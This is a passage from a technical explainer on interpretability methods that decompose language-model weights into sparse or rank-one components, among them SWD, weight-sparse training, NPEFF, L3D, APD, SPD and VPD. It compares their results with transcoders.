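This is the data-weighted error from the discussion of BALF, with a limit on non-zero entries instead of rank. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate algorithm from the compression literature:

1. Rescale W using the input data, set one factor to the identity matrix, and set the other to the rescaled W with its smaller entries removed.
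2. Hold one factor fixed and fit the other by regularised least squares.
3. Keep the largest entries of the fitted factor, up to its share of K, and set the rest to zero. Repeat the fit several times, carrying forward a correction for the difference between the fitted and trimmed versions.
4. Swap the factors and repeat, for 40 rounds in GPT-2 small and 8 in the larger models.
5. Freeze the positions of the zeros and refit the remaining entries of one factor.

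A version without data minimises the error in W itself. Its relative error in the weights was 0.366 when K was a quarter of the number of entries in W, compared with 0.415 for the version with data. But the version with data preserved the model's predictions better, because it concentrated on directions that occur in real text.

### Comparing SWD with transcoders

Yan and colleagues replaced the output matrix of one neuron layer in each of five models and measured the increase in the model's loss. With K set to half the number of entries in W, SWD needed much less data than transcoders to reach a similar loss:

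| Model | Tokens for SWD | Tokens for transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 | 2.0 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024 | 25 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 | 25–34 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 25 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | 67–134 million |

These figures support the claim that SWD uses less than 1% of the data, but the comparison favours SWD because it starts from the matrix it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to learn the same linear map from examples. Transcoders are also designed to replace a whole neuron layer, including the non-linear step. When Yan and colleagues replaced a whole layer of GPT-2 small, SWD still needed far less data but no longer had a consistent advantage in finding small circuits.

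To find circuits, they ranked components by their estimated contribution to a task, then replaced all but the top few with their average values and measured how much task performance remained. They also tested replacing only the top components. The tasks included indirect object identification and choosing a later year than the one in the prompt. In the single-matrix tests, SWD generally needed fewer connections than transcoders for the same result. In one version of the year task, it needed 12,303 non-zero weights, compared with 184,320 for a transcoder.

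Part of that difference comes from counting connections. A transcoder feature for this matrix normally has all 3,840 possible connections, so 184,320 connections are only 48 features. But SWD usually needed fewer components as well as fewer connections. It also needed fewer connections than SVD and a random rotation, two exact factorisations with dense factors, so its advantage over them comes from its sparse factors. On the indirect object task, SVD and the random rotation needed about as few components as SWD.

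Evidence about what the components mean is limited. Yan and colleagues examined six components from the year task, using labels written by a language model, and four related to numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn that the factorisation may depend on the data, the starting values and K. The test on Qwen3.5-27B, by far the largest model, covered only one matrix.

### Training networks with sparse weights

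Another option is to build sparsity into the network from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until about one weight in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a feature over many dimensions of the residual stream.

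Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else in the network at its average activation. These circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. Performance on a task dropped severely when they removed its circuit and kept the rest of the network.

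The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron responds positively to both single and double quotes. A second responds positively to double quotes and negatively to single quotes. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type. If a stands for a double quote and b for a single quote, these neurons compute a+b and a−b, the pair that seemed like a mixture in the example matrix. Here they are the natural components, because the head uses the presence of a quote and its type separately.

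Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The sparse model did make these mistakes, and so did similarly capable dense models. Correctly predicting behaviour on new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than finding a small circuit alone. The shared mistakes also suggest that sparse and dense models may have some mechanisms in common.

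The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. Changing a quote-type feature in the sparse model then changed the quote that the dense model predicted, but they describe these results as preliminary. According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the sparse training and found that the resulting small circuits could be unfaithful to the model's computation.

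SWD may produce a sparse network with less training. Yan and colleagues factorised all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices of GPT-2 small, and the accumulated errors resulted in a loss of 3.90. They then adjusted the non-zero entries on further text, which reduced the loss to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start reached 3.45 with about the same number of non-zero weights. SWD used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse training used 2.9 billion, although the first figure excludes the text used to train GPT-2. The adjustment trained the factors to predict text rather than to match GPT-2, so a similar loss doesn't guarantee that they preserve its mechanisms.

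### Describing single weights

If a network has few enough connections, each one might have its own explanation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on four models: one from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained by Drori, and the dense Pythia-70M. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to identify those places from the nearby tokens.

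To score a function, they restored the weight only at the positions the function selected and measured the share of the lost performance that came back. They then did the same at only the other positions, where little should come back. The score is the smaller of the first share and one minus the second. A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75 and selected no more than half of all positions. Within that limit, a function that selected positions at random would score at most about 0.5.

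The abstract reports that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have a single short description of when they matter. The detailed results depend on how strictly one checks the descriptions on new text:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
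| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the percentages refer to non-zero weights. The gap between sparse and dense models is more reliable than the exact rates. Changing the language model shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Their functions also use only nearby tokens, so they can miss weights with a clear role. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best function that could use only the current token scored −0.98, but one that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83.

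## Learning weight components from what each input needs

SWD limits how many connections each component has, but the network still uses every component on every input. Another way to choose among the many factorisations of a matrix is to find which parts of the weights the network needs for each input. If it repeatedly needs the same weights together, those weights probably belong to one mechanism.

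In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but they expect a single direction in the space of all the weights to implement it. Changing the weights along that direction should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact. Removing that part of the weights should make no difference on any other input.

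The example matrix W, with rows a, b and a+b, shows how this can settle the choice of factorisation. Suppose every input is either a or b. On input a, the component that reads b outputs zero, so the network needs only the component that reads a. If we use a+b and a−b instead, the first component outputs (1,1,2), the second outputs (1,−1,0), and the network needs both to produce the correct output, (2,0,2). A method that minimises the number of components needed per input will therefore choose a and b. This choice depends on the data as well as the weights. If every input were either a+b or a−b, the method would choose the other pair for the same W.

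To measure what an input needs, some researchers use gradients to estimate the effect of a small change to the weights, and others remove parts of the weights and run the network again.

### Factorising each input's sensitivity to the weights

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, introduced a gradient method called NPEFF. Suppose a model gives the probability p(y|x) to each possible answer y for an input x. Put all n weights into one vector θ, and let s_y be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to θ. The per-example Fisher matrix is

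F(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) s_y s_yᵀ.

If we change the weights by a small vector δ, the model's predictions on input x change by about ½δᵀF(x)δ in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. F(x) therefore shows which directions in weight space affect the predictions on x.

NPEFF approximates these matrices for all inputs with one shared set of directions:

F(xᵢ) ≈ cᵢ₁h₁h₁ᵀ + cᵢ₂h₂h₂ᵀ + …, with every cᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

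Each h is a component, and cᵢⱼ measures how strongly input i relies on component j. For example, if a model answers yes with probability p and its log-odds are θ·x, then F(x) = p(1−p)xxᵀ. The inputs a and b give multiples of aaᵀ and bbᵀ, so two components are enough to recover a and b. The input a+b contains no new pattern, but it gives a multiple of (a+b)(a+b)ᵀ, which is not a non-negative combination of aaᵀ and bbᵀ, so it needs a third component.

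Writing out F(x) would be impossible for a real model. In a later version of the paper, Matena and Raffel use SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, for which F(x) would have about 130 quadrillion entries. They avoid this as follows:

1. For each input, compute a matrix with one row, √p(y|x) s_y, for each possible answer. Multiplying its transpose by the matrix itself would give F(x). (With a large vocabulary, they replace the answers with a few random combinations of them.)
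2. Shorten each row with a random projection, which approximately preserves dot products. Most of their experiments use 16,192 numbers per row.
3. Rescale the inputs' matrices to the same size, because otherwise a few atypical inputs would dominate the error.
4. Hold the coefficients fixed and improve the h's by gradient descent for 1,000 steps.
5. For another 3,000 steps, alternate between improving the h's and updating the coefficients with a multiplicative rule like the one in NMF.

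The resulting h's lie in the projected space, so Matena and Raffel use compressed sensing to find the corresponding weights. This method can reconstruct a long vector from a short projection if most of the long vector's entries are zero. They expect this sparsity because most weights should be irrelevant to any one behaviour.

They report that human and automated evaluations matched the components to heuristics the model uses in text tasks, and that changing the weights along a component's direction selectively disrupted that component's role. NPEFF also separated several influences on one prediction better than sparse autoencoders or methods that cluster gradients. A version that takes less compute uses only the gradient for the most likely answer. It works about as well when there are few possible answers, but misses some influences when there are many possible answers.

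### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, factorise gradients directly. Their method, L3D, asks which changes to the weights would move the output for one input towards or away from the output for another. If D measures the difference between two outputs and y′ is the output for a second, randomly chosen input, the vector to factorise is

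z = the gradient of D(f(x, θ), y′) with respect to θ, with y′ held fixed.

L3D learns two matrices, V_in and V_out, that compress and rebuild these gradients, much as a sparse autoencoder does with activations. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pair every input in the batch with a random reference output and compute z.
2. Calculate V_in z, which has one entry for each component.
3. Keep the largest 10% of these entries across the batch, set the rest to zero, and multiply by V_out to get the reconstruction ẑ.
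4. Adjust both matrices to reduce ‖z − ẑ‖/‖z‖, then rescale the columns of V_out to length one.

The columns of V_out are the components. To save memory, L3D restricts each one to a low rank in every weight matrix.

If W is the whole network and D is half the squared error, the gradient is (Wx − y′)xᵀ. For the input a and the reference output Wb, this is (2,−2,0)aᵀ. L3D would therefore find the read direction a, but the write direction would leave out neuron 3, which responds equally to a and b, so changing it wouldn't help turn one output into the other. With a reference output of zero, the gradient would be (2,0,2)aᵀ, which is proportional to the component that W contains. L3D's components are useful directions in which to change the weights, and they don't have to add up to the weights.

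In one test, Chrisman and colleagues trained a network with a narrow middle layer to compute ten outputs, each a different random combination of ten inputs. L3D found ten components, each mainly responsible for one input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%. The coefficients recovered from these components correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92). In short trials on trained models, the reconstruction error was 40% for an attention layer of a small story-writing model and 23% for a block of an image classifier. In the image classifier trial, 40% of the components were unused.

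The main risk with both methods is that a gradient describes only very small changes. Chrisman and colleagues found that larger changes along one component still mostly affected the right outputs in their toy networks, but they say this might not hold for every circuit. A part of the weights can be essential even though the gradient along it is close to zero, as with the attention head that already attends almost entirely to one token.

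### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, requires the components to add up to the network's weights and tests them by removing some. Each component P₁, P₂, … is as large as the whole network, so it can include weights from any layer. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the average squared entry of θ − (P₁ + P₂ + …). It is zero when the components add up to the original weights exactly.
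- The minimality loss is D(f(x, θ), f(x, κ)), where κ is the sum of only the components that seem most important for x. APD estimates their importance from gradients and keeps a fixed number, k per input on average.
- The simplicity loss takes the singular values of every weight matrix in the active components, raises them to a power p between 0 and 1, and adds them up. With p = ½, a matrix with singular values 5 and 0 costs 2.24, whereas one with 3 and 4 costs 3.73, although the sum of squared entries is 25 in both cases. This favours components of low rank.

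Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks whose correct components they thought they knew. The first was the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, which compresses its input features into fewer dimensions and then recovers them. Each feature uses its own column of the weight matrix, so each expected component is a rank-one matrix with one of these columns and zeros elsewhere. With 5 features in 2 dimensions, APD found all five components, whereas SVD and NMF can return at most two. The average cosine similarity with the true columns was 0.998, but the components were about 11% too short. They speculate that this shrinkage comes from a trade-off between the minimality and simplicity losses. They also suspect that strong interference between the features made each component include small parts of the others.

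The second network had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to take part in several computations. For each input, APD found a component that used the same neurons as the original network. When Braun and colleagues removed half the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output usually changed little. It changed much more when they removed those too. Some components also contained part of a second computation. In a third network, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers, APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two computations.

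APD was impractical for larger networks because each of its many components is the size of the network, so storing them takes a lot of memory. The results also depended heavily on k, and nobody knows in advance how many mechanisms a real network uses on each input.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems in June 2025. Their method, SPD, changes three things.

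First, SPD learns a set of rank-one components uvᵀ for each weight matrix instead of components the size of the network. A matrix can have more components than dimensions, so the method can still handle superposition. Because the components already have the lowest possible rank, SPD doesn't need a simplicity loss, which removes one likely cause of shrinkage. However, a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several matrices appears as several components, which someone has to group afterwards.

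The second change replaces gradient estimates and the fixed number k with causal importance, a learned value g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. Removing a component should not affect the output if g is 0, but the component has to stay if g is 1. A small neural network for each component predicts g from v·x, where x is the vector that enters the weight matrix. A penalty keeps g as low as possible.

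Third, SPD tests many combinations of removals, whereas APD always removed all the apparently unimportant components at once. SPD multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1, so it removes some almost completely and others hardly at all, and trains the components so that the network's output still matches the original. This also makes training more stable, because nearly every component receives a training signal on every input, whereas in APD only the selected components did.

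The following results are for the toy networks. Length means the length of the learned columns relative to the true ones.

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Cosine 0.998, length 0.89 | Cosine 1.000, length 0.99 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Cosine 0.996, length 0.94 | Cosine 1.000, length 1.01 |
| The same two networks with an identity matrix in the middle | Failed | Cosine 1.000, lengths 0.99 and 1.03 |
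| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | One component per function, some mixed | One component per function in the input matrix |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | More components mixed | Found the functions, but depended on the random seed |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | Struggled with this depth | Found the functions, but depended on the random seed |

The networks with an identity matrix are a test for feature splitting. A transcoder trained on the identity matrix could keep adding narrower features, because the number of features doesn't depend on the weights. SPD could use up to 20 components for the 2×2 identity matrix and used two, the fewest that can add up to it.

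The two methods give different results for the network with 100 functions and one layer. APD split the matrix that follows the neurons into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 components that were nearly all active on every input, which suggests a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and APD went wrong because of a poor choice of k. They point out that SPD reproduces the original computation more cleanly. But they also say they hadn't originally known what to expect for this matrix, so it can't serve as a test with a known answer. The results for the superposition networks are stronger evidence because the expected components follow directly from how those networks work.

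### Adversarial Parameter Decomposition step by step

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends SPD to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers found that random removals were not enough at this scale, so their method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), also searches for the most damaging ones. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components and a remainder: W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact at every stage of training.
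2. Run the original model on a batch of text and record the vector that enters each weight matrix.
3. Feed these vectors to an importance network, which predicts g for every component at every token position. The importance of Δ is always 0, since the model should never need it.
4. Choose a mask for every component at every position, m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a number from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the mask must be 1. If g = 0.2, it can be anything from 0.2 to 1, and r = 0.5 gives 0.6.
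5. Build the masked matrix W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_ΔΔ at each position. Do this for a random selection of the weight matrices and leave the others unchanged.
6. Run the model with the masked matrices and compare its predictions with the original ones. Do this once with random values of r and once with values that an optimiser has chosen to make the difference as large as possible.
7. Update the components and the importance network to reduce the total loss.

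The masks must be able to take any value between g and 1. If they always equalled g, the importance network could produce masks that lead the model to the right answer even if the components didn't reflect the original computation. The wider range makes this much harder because the output also has to stay the same when the masks are larger than g.

The total loss has five terms. Let B be the number of token positions in the batch, N the number of weights in the decomposed matrices, and D the KL divergence between the original and masked predictions. For each component, let n be the sum of gᵖ over all positions, which is roughly the number of positions that need the component.

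| Loss | Formula | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Average D, with r chosen to maximise it | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Average D, with each r drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Importance | (1/B) Σ n, summed over all components | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | (1/B) Σ n log₂(1 + n), summed over all components | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | (1/N) × the sum of the squared entries of every Δ | 10,000,000 |

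The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, an importance of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.25, a quarter of the penalty for full importance, which makes training easier. By the end, an importance of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.76, so there is little to gain from leaving a component half-important.

### When components cancel or duplicate each other

Suppose on some input one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only the first lowers it by 3, and removing only the second raises it by 3.

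Masks m₁ and m₂ change the output by 3(m₁ − m₂). If both components had an importance of 0, masks of 1 and 0 would be allowed, and the error would be 3. If both had importance g, the largest possible error would be 3(1 − g), which is 0 only when g = 1. VPD therefore counts both components as needed. APD could treat both as unnecessary, because it tests only the removal of all inactive components at once.

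The stricter test matters for editing models. If a researcher deletes some components to erase knowledge of biology, the deletion shouldn't affect inputs on which those components have zero importance. But under APD's test, a deleted component could have been cancelling one that the researcher left in place, so behaviour unrelated to biology could change.

Duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose two components each contribute 3, but a later layer caps the total at 3. Either component can then be removed as long as the other stays. VPD can keep the output unchanged by giving one an importance of 1 and the other 0, but the losses don't determine which. Giving both an importance of 0.5 also preserves the output. Compared with a penalty of 1 for the first option, the penalty for this even split is 0.5 at the start of training and about 1.5 at the end. A component with low importance may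 therefore be active but duplicate what another component does.

### Random and adversarial masks

Random masks can miss serious errors when many components are involved. For example, if 100 components have zero importance, and 50 of them add 1 to an output while the other 50 subtract 1, the error under random masks averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 2.9. The worst choice of masks removes all the components of one sign and keeps the others, which gives an error of 50. Training with random masks would almost never encounter this case. When the researchers trained a version of VPD without the adversarial loss, the optimiser could find masks that did much more damage than random ones.

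But requiring the decomposition to work under every possible mask would be too strict. In a network with superposition, many inactive mechanisms each add a little interference, and the total stays small because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. An optimiser that could choose any mask could remove only the negative contributions, and VPD would then have to count all these mechanisms as needed.

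VPD therefore prevents the optimiser from fitting its masks to a single input. The researchers evaluate each decomposition using the same values of r for the whole batch. Interference varies between inputs, so a mask that exploits it on one input should do little harm on others, while a systematic flaw will show up on many.

During training, each slot in the batch, such as the seventh token of the third text, keeps its own values of r from one batch to the next, because starting a new search for every batch would take too long. The optimiser adjusts these values three times per training step. The text in the slot keeps changing, so the values can't adapt to one text for long. The researchers warn that values kept this way could get stuck and stop revealing flaws, so they start from fresh values in evaluation.

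### Why frequent components cost more

Even a rank-one component can combine two unrelated mechanisms. For example, u(a−b)ᵀ adds u when the input contains a and subtracts u when it contains b. We can split it into uaᵀ and −ubᵀ without changing the weights. In some of their decompositions, the researchers noticed components like this, which had one role for strongly positive inputs and another for strongly negative ones.

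Splitting the combined component doesn't reduce the importance loss. If 50 tokens contain a and another 50 contain b, the combined component is needed on 100 tokens and adds 100 to the loss. The two separate components are needed on 50 tokens each, so together they also add 100.

The frequency loss is n log₂(1 + n). It gives

- 100 × log₂(101) ≈ 666 for the combined component, and
- 2 × 50 × log₂(51) ≈ 567 for the two separate components.

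Splitting now gives a lower total. Cutting the component into two halves with the same directions would give a higher total, about 1,332, because all 100 tokens would need both halves.

The researchers partly justify this formula through description length, the number of bits needed to describe how the model computes its outputs. If a component is important on many tokens, a small error in it affects the output on all of them, so its description must be more precise. The number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often the component is important. But the researchers chose the formula largely by trial and error, and say they aren't confident that it is the best one.

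The frequency loss could also have the side effect of splitting a single mechanism. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a layer represents sweet recipes as (1, 0.3) and savoury ones as (1, −0.3), and that the next matrix reads only the first coordinate. The read direction (1, 0) is the sum of (½, 5/3) and (½, −5/3). The first gives 1 for sweet recipes and 0 for savoury ones, and the second does the opposite. Using these as two components leaves a remainder of zero, and with 50 recipes of each kind, the frequency loss again falls from 666 to 567.

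Requiring components to add up to the weights limits feature splitting but doesn't always prevent it. In a real model, recipes would also vary along the second coordinate for other reasons. The split components would respond strongly to that variation, and both would often be needed, which would make the split less attractive.

### What VPD costs to run

Rank-one components require much less memory than APD's components. The researchers decomposed 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, into 38,912 components. Storing the u and v vectors takes about 121 million numbers, roughly four times as many as the matrices contain. APD would have required about 1.1 trillion for the same number of components.

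The importance network now uses most of the memory. Each of SPD's small networks takes a single number as input, but whether the model needs a component can depend on what happens elsewhere in the model. VPD therefore uses one large transformer that receives the inputs to all 24 matrices at every position. Based on the dimensions in the paper, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

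The main run processed 13.1 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52.4 billion used to train the original model. The transcoders trained for comparison used 500 million tokens each. VPD also uses more compute per token than ordinary training, because each step runs the original model, the importance network and several masked versions of the model. The original model is very small, and the researchers expect larger language models to need a larger importance network and possibly more adversarial updates per step.

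### Tuning and signs of failure

Before the main training, the researchers spend 400 steps fitting the components to the weights alone. They fix the two reconstruction coefficients at 0.5 and adjust the others around them. The importance coefficient, the learning rate and the learning rate of the adversarial optimiser usually need the most tuning. The researchers suggest starting with the frequency coefficient at half the importance coefficient, and increasing the remainder coefficient by factors of ten until the unmasked components reproduce the model almost perfectly.

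The method is less sensitive to the number of components, provided there are somewhat more than the model needs, ideally up to twice as many. Sorting the components by the logarithm of their average importance after a trial run usually shows a sharp drop between those in use and the rest. In the main run, about 10,000 of the 38,912 components were in use.

Batch size also affects the balance between the losses, because n is a count over the batch. Doubling the batch roughly doubles n, which adds about 1 to log₂(1 + n) for every component in regular use. This has nearly the same effect as increasing the importance coefficient by the frequency coefficient, here from 0.0002 to 0.0003. Changing the batch size will therefore probably require retuning both coefficients.

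The total loss is a poor guide to progress. At the end of the main run it was 24.6, and the remainder term contributed about 24.0 of that, so even a large improvement in reconstruction would barely have changed the total. The researchers recommend watching the reconstruction loss under fresh adversarial masks and the average number of components with non-zero importance at each position. That number should end up well below the rank of the original matrices, because otherwise the decomposition hasn't simplified anything. It normally starts high and falls as p decreases, so a high value early in training isn't a sign of failure.

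| Sign at the end of a run | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Poor reconstruction, and importances well below 1 even for components the model clearly uses | Importance coefficient too high |
| Many components active at once, including several for the same feature | Importance coefficient too low |
| Few components, each active in unrelated contexts | Frequency coefficient too low |
| Poor reconstruction even with every mask set to 1 and the remainder left out | Remainder coefficient too low |
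| Good reconstruction with random masks but not with fresh adversarial ones | Adversarial optimiser too weak or stuck during training |

In the SPD experiments, SPD split the rank-50 mechanism into about 100 components when the importance coefficient was too high. This warning sign was partly due to a technical fault that let SPD's masks fall slightly below zero. Most of the splitting disappeared when the VPD researchers prevented negative masks.

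According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a decomposition trained directly for good reconstruction with the masks set equal to g could score almost perfectly on this measure without capturing more of the model's computation, so a good score is not reassuring. A better check, suggested by Bushnaq and colleagues, is to insert a known mechanism into the model, such as an identity matrix between two layers, and see whether the method recovers it as a single block.

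## What learned weight components have shown in language models

Nobody knows the correct components of a trained language model in advance, so researchers can't run the checks that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues used on toy networks. Instead, they test whether the components reproduce the model's predictions, whether anyone can describe them, and whether editing them has the expected effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports all three tests for a 67-million-parameter language model.

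### A model in about 10,000 components

Each of the model's four layers has six attention heads and 3,072 neurons. Of the 38,912 components available for its 24 decomposed matrices, 9,972 were in use at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, a token position needed 205 of these, or about 2%. That is eight or nine per matrix, although each matrix could have a rank of up to 768. The number in use varied a lot between layers, with 3,709 in the first and only 848 in the second.

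How well the components reproduce the model depends on the masks. The researchers left out the remainder Δ and measured the loss on new text. They also looked up how far through its own training the original model had been when it reached the same loss:

| Masks | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All equal to 1 | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between the importance g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
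| 1 where g is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 where g is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 where g is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that the components add up to nearly the original weights. The fourth row is a better test of the explanation because it keeps only the roughly 205 components that each position supposedly needs. This raises the loss by 0.23, to a level the original model had reached after about an eighth of its training. Much of what the model learned later is therefore missing when only these components are kept.

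Few other methods report this measure. The researchers found one comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovered about as much when it replaced all the layers, but its model was far smaller. The comparison also assumes that the developers of both models balanced model size and training data about equally well.

### Stronger adversarial masks

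To test how well the decomposition withstands adversarial masks, the researchers ran the optimiser for different numbers of steps and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions:

| Optimisation steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 would result if the masked model gave the expected tokens a little less than half their original probability. For a divergence of 25, it would have to give them less than a ten-billionth. So a longer search finds combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal destroys the model's predictions.

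The researchers reply that complete robustness isn't the aim, because an unrestricted optimiser can exploit the interference that superposition causes. They suggest asking which removals someone studying or editing the model would realistically make, and on which inputs. If the damaging combinations are too contrived to come up, the decomposition can still be useful.

One realistic use is to combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of components explains the model's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second, a model containing both sets should still give the right output on both, even though each input now has extra components switched on. If this works repeatedly, explanations of single inputs can build up into an explanation of the whole model. The researchers don't know how much robustness this requires or whether their decomposition has enough. They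 suspect that a better optimiser could make it considerably more robust, which would mean the results at 160 steps are partly due to flaws in the current method.

### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared VPD with per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one neuron layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and write to several. In each case, they replaced all four neuron layers at once and measured how much the loss increased for a given number of active parts.

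Counting the parts fairly is difficult because VPD needs components in two matrices to replace one neuron layer, whereas a cross-layer feature contributes to several layers at once. The researchers therefore counted active parts per module, per reconstructed layer output, and by the total number of parameters in them. VPD had a smaller increase in loss for the same sparsity under all three counts.

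However, VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output. The comparison used the loss on final predictions, which favoured VPD. VPD's advantage disappeared when the training and test objectives matched, but VPD held up better than the transcoders when they differed.

VPD seems to describe the neuron layers about as concisely as transcoders do. The case for using it therefore depends on its other properties, mainly that its components add up to the model's own weights and that it handles attention the same way as neuron layers.

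### The intruder test

The researchers used the intruder test to measure how easy components are to describe. They gave a language model several passages in which a component is active and one, the intruder, in which it isn't, and asked it to identify the intruder. This should be easy if the component responds to a recognisable kind of text. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

VPD's score improved greatly when only components with importance above 0.1 counted as active. This filter seems reasonable, since removing all components below 0.1 raised the loss by only 0.01 more than removing those with zero importance. With the filter, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the final predictions.

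The intruder test doesn't check what a component does. A component could be active only on place names and still write something unrelated to places. A set of components could also score well even if they all responded to the same kind of text.

### Does VPD split features?

The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available components to test whether VPD splits features as sparse dictionaries do. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 components, with similar sparsity and reconstruction. This test counted a component as used if it was active at least once per million tokens, so these figures aren't comparable with the 9,972 above. The transcoders used nearly all their features whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

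Flexible masks help to explain the difference. Suppose a component adds 1 to an output on 100 similar recipes. We could replace it with 100 copies, each important for only one recipe, and add another component that subtracts the surplus so that the components still sum to the original weights. With each mask equal to g, the output is still 1. But if the masks half-activate the other 99 copies and remove the subtracting component, the output becomes 50.5, so VPD would penalise this decomposition heavily.

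The result is good evidence that VPD doesn't split features just because more components are available, but weaker evidence that its components are as broad as the model's mechanisms. The earlier example of sweet and savoury recipes showed that the frequency loss can favour splitting a component into two that add up to it exactly. This effect doesn't depend on the number of available components, so the count would stay flat even if VPD had split some mechanisms this way. Varying the frequency coefficient would test for such splitting more directly.

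### How query and key components pair up

VPD decomposes the query matrix of all six heads together, and does the same for the key matrix. A query component therefore has one read direction but writes a separate piece of its vector to each head. Let c stand for a query component and k for a key component, and let u_c and u_k be the pieces that they write to one head. The score that this head gives to position j from position i is

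sᵢⱼ = Σ_c Σ_k (v_c·xᵢ) (u_cᵀRu_k) (v_k·xⱼ),

where R is the rotary rotation for the distance between i and j. The middle factor is a fixed number for each pair of components, head and distance. The other two depend on the text. A pair adds to the score only if the query component finds its pattern at position i, the key component finds its pattern at position j, and the fixed number is large enough at that distance.

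In the second layer, 15 query components and 48 key components were in use, giving 720 possible pairs. In one pair, each component had the largest weights in its matrix and was important on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%). The pair's fixed number was high at short distances and low or negative at longer ones, so the pair makes a head attend to recent tokens.

This pattern was strongest in one head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but the same pair of components also operated in other heads. Researchers who treat heads as the basic units would probably call the first one the previous-token head and look no further. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it strongly. Removing any other query component had no distinguishable effect on average attention to recent tokens. These removals are important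 evidence because a component with weights in several heads doesn't necessarily do anything useful in all of them.

The heads may share this component because together they can copy more information than one head could. The researchers compared the heads' OV matrices and found that most heads seemed to read from different parts of the residual stream, but they describe this evidence as weak.

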